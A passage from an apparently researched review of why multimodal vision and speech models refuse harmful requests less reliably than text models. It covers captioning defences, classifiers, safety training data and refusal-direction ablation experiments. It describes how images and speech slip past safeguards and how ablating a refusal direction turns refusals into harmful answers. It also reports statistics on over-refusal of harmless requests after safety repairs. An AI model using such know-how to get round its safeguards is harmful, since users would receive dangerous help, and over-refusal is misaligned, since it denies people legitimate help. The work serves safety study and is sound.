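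Conversion works best when the harm is easy to name, as with a printed phrase or an obviously illegal act, and can fail when the harm is subtler. ECSO describes the picture only if the model judges its first answer harmful, so the picture is never converted if the model misses the danger. A description can also leave out what matters. In one of Gou and colleagues' examples, a general caption of two elephants omitted their positions, which the question was about, while a caption written with the question in mind included them. Similarly, a caption that mentioned "two cleaning products" would omit that one contains bleach and the other acid. Even with a complete caption, the model would have to work out that they are dangerous together, and the poor scores on the written sentences in *CSR-Bench* suggest that it often wouldn't.

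### Transcripts and external classifiers

The equivalent for speech is to check a transcript before the model answers. Like a cascade, this suits requests that are harmful because of their words, but it misses whatever the transcript leaves out.

Written notes about the speaker or the background could restore some of this. In VoxSafeBench, the safest text model, when given a note that the speaker was a child, responded appropriately far more often than the best speech model did when given the child's voice. But the researchers wrote those notes themselves, and a working system would first need to detect that the speaker is a child. Losing the background can also make a harmless request, such as one about a video game, look harmful.

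Another option is an external classifier, a separate model that checks requests or answers. A classifier that checks each part of a request separately will almost inevitably miss harm that arises only when the parts are combined. Microsoft's Azure filter rated 94.8 percent of the SIUO inputs safe, and Google's Gemini filter passed 96.0 percent. The researchers took these figures as confirmation that their inputs were harmless, which was true of each input on its own.

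A classifier that judges the picture and the text together could in principle do better, but the models Palaskar and colleagues tested on this task fell short of human annotators. The best model's F1, a score that penalises both missed harm and false alarms, was 74.6 at separating unsafe pairs from all others, compared with 91 for individual annotators. The models also tended to label a pair unsafe if either part looked unsafe, even when the combination was educational or otherwise acceptable.

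Making the model less cautious reduces needless refusals but also makes it answer more unsafe requests. In a separate test of how models respond, changing the instructions lowered Gemini 1.5's refusal rate from 62.4 to 10.4 percent for borderline requests and from 90.8 to 53.9 percent for unsafe ones.

Checking the answer may be more promising than checking the request, because the answer often states the danger openly. Instructions to pour two named chemicals into one bucket are easier to recognise as harmful than a photograph of two bottles. ECSO's first step checks the answer, but MM-SafetyBench wasn't designed around combined harm, so ECSO's results on that benchmark don't show how well such a check would catch it.

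### Safety data in the missing form

The remaining remedy is to train the model to refuse harmful requests that arrive as images or sound, which text training never taught it to do. Zong and colleagues' results with VLGuard already suggested this approach, since safety examples with pictures worked where text-only ones had failed.

Shayegani and colleagues tested the same idea for locations. They trained versions of Qwen3-VL 8B on different mixtures of safety data, keeping the encoder and projector frozen.

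| Safety data | Refused in words (%) | Refused as location (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none added | 78.0 | 9.7 | 15.3 |
| answers in words only | 86.5 | 1.8 | 27.3 |
| locations only | 95.6 | 94.2 | 55.0 |
| both | 92.9 | 96.5 | 24.7 |

*The first two columns are for direct harm. The last is for a separate set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.*

Safety data with answers in words made the model refuse more often in words, but did not help when it had to give a location. Safety data with locations helped with both. The comparison is uneven, because the words-only mixture contained 20 refusals and the locations-only mixture 100. But those 20 were enough to change the written answers, so quantity alone probably doesn't explain why they didn't affect locations.

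The model trained on both kinds also refused 68.9 percent of location requests that involved physical danger around robots, up from 4.9 percent, although its training data contained no such requests. After training, the hidden states of harmful requests lay farther along a refusal direction computed from text. The new examples may therefore have connected location requests to the existing refusal mechanism instead of creating another one.

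Combined harm needs a different kind of example, because the right response can depend on what the user intends. If someone sends the photograph of the two cleaning products and says only to follow the labels, they may mean to use one or both. Cai and colleagues built 3,912 dialogues around such ambiguities. In each, the model asks a short question, and the user gives either a safe reply or one that confirms the dangerous plan. The model learns to help if the reply is safe and to refuse with a warning if it confirms the danger.

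A score determines when to ask:

u = 0.5 × uncertainty + 0.5 × risk

Uncertainty and risk both run from 0 to 1, and the model asks a clarifying question when u is at least 0.65. If it is unsure which of two harmless phrasings is right, with an uncertainty of 0.9 and a risk of 0.1, u is 0.5 and it continues without asking. With an uncertainty of 0.5 and a risk of 0.9, u is 0.7 and it asks. A model that is confident in the dangerous reading never asks, because an uncertainty below 0.3 keeps u under the threshold even at the highest risk.

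After this training, Qwen2.5-VL had an average safety score of 82.8 and refused 19.7 percent of harmless requests, compared with 76.2 and 38.4 percent with an earlier method from the same group. More cautious instructions had failed to improve both measures together. However, another language model played the users in the training dialogues, and a real person who planned to mix the products could say that they would use only one.

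## Evidence that separates the three explanations

To help determine which of the three explanations is right, researchers can change how a model is trained or alter its hidden states. Observing that the model answers a harmful request containing an image isn't enough. The bypass explanation is that the refusal mechanism works but images and speech fail to trigger it. The erosion explanation is that multimodal training weakened the mechanism. The word-dependence explanation is that the model learned to refuse harmful wording, but not harmful sights and sounds.

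| Question | Bypass | Erosion | Word dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a frozen language model still show the gap? | Yes | No | Yes, when the harm isn't in words |
| Does refusal depend on the projector or on later layers? | Later layers, through the direction learned from text | Later layers, whose weights have changed | Later layers, once the input has become word-like |
| Does earlier fusion remove the gap? | It narrows it if images come to resemble text | Yes, if refusal training comes last | No, if safety examples are still mostly text |
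| How much new data does a repair need? | Little, and it should carry over to new harms | Little, and written refusals should help | More, with examples in each form |

### Does a frozen language model still show the gap?

Llama 3.2 Vision 11B has the safety gap even though Meta left its language weights unchanged, so damage to those weights can't be the only cause. But freezing the weights doesn't by itself determine whether a gap appears, because a larger model of the same design may not have one. *SafeMT* (2025) compared text-only and multimodal requests from MM-SafetyBench and found that every model except Llama 3.2 Vision 90B was safer with text alone.

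Llama's gap is also consistent with a wider form of erosion, in which the added parts learn to make the model comply. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* trained projectors for frozen language models on 131,072 conversations whose answers contained no reasoning. The projectors then suppressed the models' reasoning, and reinforcement learning that changed only the projector restored it. If visual tokens can suppress reasoning, a projector trained only on helpful answers might also learn to suppress refusal, but the study did not test this.

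A speech experiment could separate learned compliance from the wider form of erosion. Kielian and colleagues trained only a matrix, its bias and two normalisation layers, and attached them to chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, which had learned from text alone. Researchers could train one projector through the language model's output and another only to reproduce word embeddings, as in SpeechMapper's first stage, so that the second was never rewarded for a helpful answer. Suppose both conveyed the words equally well. If both led to fewer refusals than text, learned compliance could not explain the gap. If only the first led to fewer refusals, the wider form of erosion would be the better explanation.

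### Does refusal depend on the projector or on later layers?

In September 2026, Foo and Lee studied this question in five speech models. They took 588 harmful requests in 14 categories from public collections and paired each with a harmless request on the same subject. For example, they paired a request to write malware with a question about how incident responders contain it. They converted all the requests to audio with a speech synthesiser.

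Foo and Lee measured refusal from the scores for the first token of the reply. A model that refuses usually begins with a word such as "I'm" or "Sorry", and one that complies with a word such as "Sure" or "Here". The refusal margin compares the two groups:

G = log Σ exp(score of each refusal opening) − log Σ exp(score of each compliant opening)

If refusal openings have a total probability of 0.9 and compliant ones 0.1, G is log 9, or about 2.2. A fall of 7.10 in G makes a refusal opening about 1,200 times less likely relative to a compliant one.

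The researchers used Arditi and colleagues' method to compute a refusal direction at each layer they tested, then removed it from one layer at a time and measured the change in G. They did the same with the projector's output. To check that the directions were not specific to certain subjects, they computed them on some categories of harm and tested them on 238 pairs from four other categories.

In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the direction at layer 16 of 28 lowered the average margin by 7.10, from 6.85 to just below zero. Removing the projector's direction lowered it by 0.013, a change about as small as that from removing a random direction. The reduction was also small at layer 8 (0.10), peaked at layer 17 (9.19) and was still 5.43 at layer 20.

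Removing 16 directions at once changed the margin by only −0.14. The model was still using the sound, because replacing the encoder's entire output with zeros lowered the margin by 4.7 in a test on 16 recordings. The projector could therefore carry information that matters for refusal in a form that the tested directions miss, for instance spread over many directions or moments.

Foo and Lee also computed a direction from the written requests, without using the speech parts of the model. Removing this text direction while the model processed speech had 99 percent of the effect of removing the direction computed from speech. Removing the speech direction while the model processed text had 73 percent of the effect of removing the text direction. The cosine between the two directions was 0.76, so they are closely aligned but not the same.

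| Model | Spoken harmful requests refused (%) | Change in G at the projector or connector | Change in G at a later layer | Refusals that became harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100 | −0.013 | −7.10 | 75 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68 | – | −4.22 | 24 |
| Voxtral | 60 | −0.004 | −5.56 | 49 |
| Ultravox | 83 | +0.40 | −7.69 | 10 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 87 | −0.07 | −6.03 | 0 |

*The last column shows what happened when the researchers removed the direction at a later layer. The margin for Audio Flamingo 3 is not comparable with the others, because its direction came from the same 41 requests used to test it.*

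The other models had the same contrast between the projector and the later layers. But a large change in the margin didn't always change the answer. Removing the direction turned three-quarters of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers but none of DeSTA2.5-Audio's, possibly because DeSTA2.5-Audio started with a larger margin.

The figure of −7.10 probably overstates the role of harm. The harmful requests were natural commands, while the harmless ones came from templates, so the direction partly captured a difference in style. When the researchers recomputed the direction with naturally worded harmless prompts, the effect at layer 16 shrank to −1.79, still far larger than the −0.03 at layer 8. However, directions computed between two groups of harmless prompts changed the margin by 0.47 on average and by as much as 1.89. The contrast between layers is therefore better established than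 the size of the effect.

All the speech was also generated by a machine from written text. Qwen2.5-Omni may convert such speech into something like an internal transcript and then refuse it as it would text. Rewording the requests preserved 75 percent of the effect, so the result doesn't depend on exact wording, but the reworded requests still expressed the harm in words. The result therefore fits both the bypass and word-dependence explanations.

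The experiment also does not show where the model computes refusal, because earlier layers could have produced the signal that passes through layer 16. The difference between harmful and harmless requests was almost perfectly readable at layer 8, but removing it there had little effect. Removing the directions from layers 8 to 15 together changed the margin by −6.01. Later layers may be able to compensate for the loss of one early direction but not of several, although layer 15 alone could account for much of this change.

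Qwen2.5-Omni refused all the harmful recordings. The study therefore shows what a successful refusal of harmful speech depends on, but refusals may fail for a different reason.

In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) added images to requests that five models had refused as text. They then subtracted the average shift that a harmless image causes in the hidden states. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5 7B, this raised refusal from 15.9 to 61.9 percent, while subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect. In all five models, the correction worked better in later layers, raising refusal by 6 to 29 points at the earliest layer tested and by 54 to 79 points at the latest.

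Those rates count replies that begin with a stock refusal phrase. When a language model classified the replies instead, it counted 81 to 95 percent as refusals before any correction, and the average gain fell from 41 to 8 points. The two measures agreed on only 43 percent of labels, so neither reliably shows how many refusals the images removed. By both measures, though, the image shift had an effect that random vectors did not.

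An image can also affect refusal without changing how the model processes the request. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) added a plain white image to 655 harmful and 1,319 harmless requests. They tested 17 models, five of them both with and without reasoning, for 22 settings in total. In 19 of these settings, the image came after the text. Each position can attend only to earlier ones, so the hidden states for the request were the same as without an image.

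The researchers measured each setting's refusal threshold:

threshold = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of harmful requests refused, F is the share of harmless requests refused, and z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, with 50 percent at zero. A lower threshold means more refusals. In Qwen3-VL 2B, the blank image lowered the threshold from −0.52 to −1.25, and refusal of harmless requests rose from 40.0 to 74.1 percent.

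The threshold moved clearly in 17 of the 22 settings, including 14 of the 19 with the image after the text. An ordinary photograph usually had a similar effect, while neutral text of the same length mostly did not. In MiMo-VL, the image lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 93.9 to 67.9 percent. Preventing later positions from attending to the image raised the rate to 96.0 percent, which suggests that the image acted on the final decision, at least in this model.

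The bypass explanation predicts such late effects but not their direction. The blank image made an answer more likely in only seven settings and less likely in ten. Zhang, Feng and colleagues don't explain why the direction varies.

They argue that their results refute Li and colleagues' conclusion that refusal depends mainly on the text, but the two studies' measurements are closer than this suggests. For the models that both studies tested, adding a blank image changed refusal of harmful requests by less than 7 points in the newer study and by at most 10 in the older one. The largest shifts came from harmless requests that sound risky and from models that Li and colleagues did not test. The text may largely determine whether a model refuses a blatantly harmful request, while the presence of an image can change its response to a borderline one.

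To find where refusals fail, researchers could take requests that a model refuses in writing but answers in speech, and copy the hidden states from the written version into the spoken one, one layer at a time. If copying them into the first layers restored refusal but correcting the later layers did not, the speech vectors would have failed to convey that the request was harmful. If correcting the later layers along the text direction restored refusal without also making the model refuse matched harmless requests, bypass would be the better explanation.

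### Does earlier fusion remove the gap?

Li and colleagues' ten models allow a rough comparison between adapted and natively multimodal models. Six are adapted models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families. The other four were released as natively multimodal: Gemma 4 31B, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, and Qwen3.5-9B with and without thinking.

| Request | Six adapted models | Four natively multimodal models |
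|---|---|---|
| Harmful question, no image | 92.4 | 93.0 |
| Harmful question, harmful picture | 91.1 | 90.7 |
| Neutral question, harmful picture | 68.3 | 60.9 |
| Neutral question, harmful request in print | 86.7 | 88.8 |

*Average refusal rates in percent, calculated from Li and colleagues' results.*

The natively multimodal models show no clear advantage. When only the picture was harmful, they refused somewhat less often than the adapted models, but their average depends heavily on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, which rarely refused. Without it, their average rises to 77.8 percent, above that of the adapted models. The two versions of Qwen3.5-9B differed more than the two groups did. The ordinary version refused 93.4 percent of these requests and the thinking version 50.8 percent.

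Both groups also relied on text neurons. Silencing these neurons lowered refusal of harmful pictures by an average of 21.5 points in the adapted models and 17.0 in the natively multimodal ones, but had almost no effect on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Training on several modalities together therefore didn't give these models an obviously separate or stronger safeguard for pictures, as word dependence predicts. But the groups differ in size, age and safety training, and four models are too few to separate these influences.

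In the blank-image results, Qwen3.5-9B was among the few models whose threshold did not clearly move. This may be a benefit of its early exposure to images, but its developers' safety training could explain it just as easily.

Encoder-free models would provide a stronger test, because text and images pass through almost all the same layers in them. None of Li and colleagues' models is described as encoder-free, and there seems to be no published comparison of how such a model refuses text and image requests. A paired test of Gemma 4 12B would be a simple start, although the Gemma 4 models with encoders differ from it in size.

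A decisive test would compare models that differ only in their design. Brown and colleagues have trained models with and without encoders on the same data, and varied when pictures enter training. Researchers could train each version on the same written refusal examples and no harmful pictures, then run a paired test. If the gap narrowed with earlier fusion or without an encoder, the form of the input vectors would matter. If it stayed the same, the missing safety examples would be the more likely cause.

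### How much new data does a repair need?

Some repairs need very little data. MMAligner raised refusal to nearly 100 percent with 200 pairs of requests, and Yin and colleagues computed their correction for LLaVA-1.5 7B from 65 prompts, without training any weights. These results support bypass over the explanation that a model must learn to recognise harm in pictures from scratch.

However, the training method matters as much as the number of examples. When Zhang and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning instead of their own method, MMAligner, on the same 200 examples, average refusal reached only 67.3 percent. They report that ordinary fine-tuning needs nearly ten times as many examples to match MMAligner. The amount of data needed therefore can't by itself identify the cause, because it varies for the same models depending on what the loss rewards.

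The kind of data is more informative. In Zong and colleagues' experiment, training on written refusals did little to make models refuse harmful instructions about pictures, which counts against erosion as the only explanation. Shayegani and colleagues found the same pattern for answers given as locations. When they trained on safety examples in that form, refusals rose in all 15 categories of harm and all nine categories of social bias they tested. Refusal spread across many subjects but had to be taught in the right form, as word dependence predicts.

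Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested two versions of LLaVA-1.5 7B with a blank image. The versions differ mainly in whether training included VLGuard's safety examples. The results suggest that safety data can even reverse the effect of an image.

| Training | Harmful requests refused: text / blank image | Harmless requests refused: text / blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Without VLGuard | 61.8 / 29.3 | 20.9 / 4.8 |
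| With VLGuard | 87.2 / 95.4 | 56.8 / 71.9 |

*All figures are percentages.*

Without these examples, an image made LLaVA more likely to answer, and with them, more likely to refuse. The models may have learned to associate images with whichever response was common in their training. This would support the wider form of erosion, in which models learn to comply when they receive a picture. It would also mean that some repairs teach models to be cautious about images in general instead of teaching them to recognize harm.

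Over-refusal after other repairs supports the same conclusion. Shayegani and colleagues cite a test in which VLGuard training raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's refusal rate on harmless requests from 21.0 to 95.0 percent. A high refusal rate after such a repair is weak evidence that the original safeguard has returned.

A better test would train separate copies of one model on written refusals, refusals of harmful pictures, or refusals paired with blank images, using increasing numbers of examples of each. If erosion is the explanation, training on written refusals should help the model refuse harmful pictures. If the blank images worked as well as the harmful pictures, the model would mainly have learned when to be cautious. Each copy should also be tested on harmless requests and on kinds of harm absent from its training.

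### Which explanations can hold together

Bypass and erosion can both occur in one model. If training on recordings weakens the late layers' response to harm, as Roh and colleagues argue, a small further loss would be enough for the model to stop refusing a spoken request that already lay close to the refusal boundary.

Bypass and word dependence can also both be true when the harm could be expressed in words. The mechanism learned from text may respond to a picture or a recording to the extent that the model turns it into something word-like. This would explain why Wang and colleagues found similar refusal rates for openly harmful text and speech in VoxSafeBench, but much weaker responses when the danger lay in the speaker's voice or surroundings.

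The bypass and word-dependence explanations differ over harm that the model has never learned to refuse in text. Under the bypass explanation, there is no existing refusal to restore, while the word-dependence explanation predicts that the model needs new examples. A refusal rate can't show which problem a model has, because it doesn't distinguish a model that missed the danger from one that noticed it but helped anyway.

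*Compositional Unalignment* (2026) separates the two by judging each reply twice.

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the danger | genuine refusal | informed compliance |
| Did not mention it | blind refusal | deflection |

Researchers could apply this grid to pictures and sounds whose danger the accompanying words don't reveal, such as a child's voice asking how to use a power drill. Many cases of informed compliance would show that the model detects the danger but fails to act on it. If most replies missed the danger, researchers would still need to check the hidden states, because a model can represent something it doesn't mention. They could then add the refusal direction learned from text, at a strength that leaves matched harmless requests unaffected. If the model then refused only the dangerous requests, it must already have been distinguishing them. If it refused neither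 group or both equally, new safety examples in pictures and sound would be a more promising fix.
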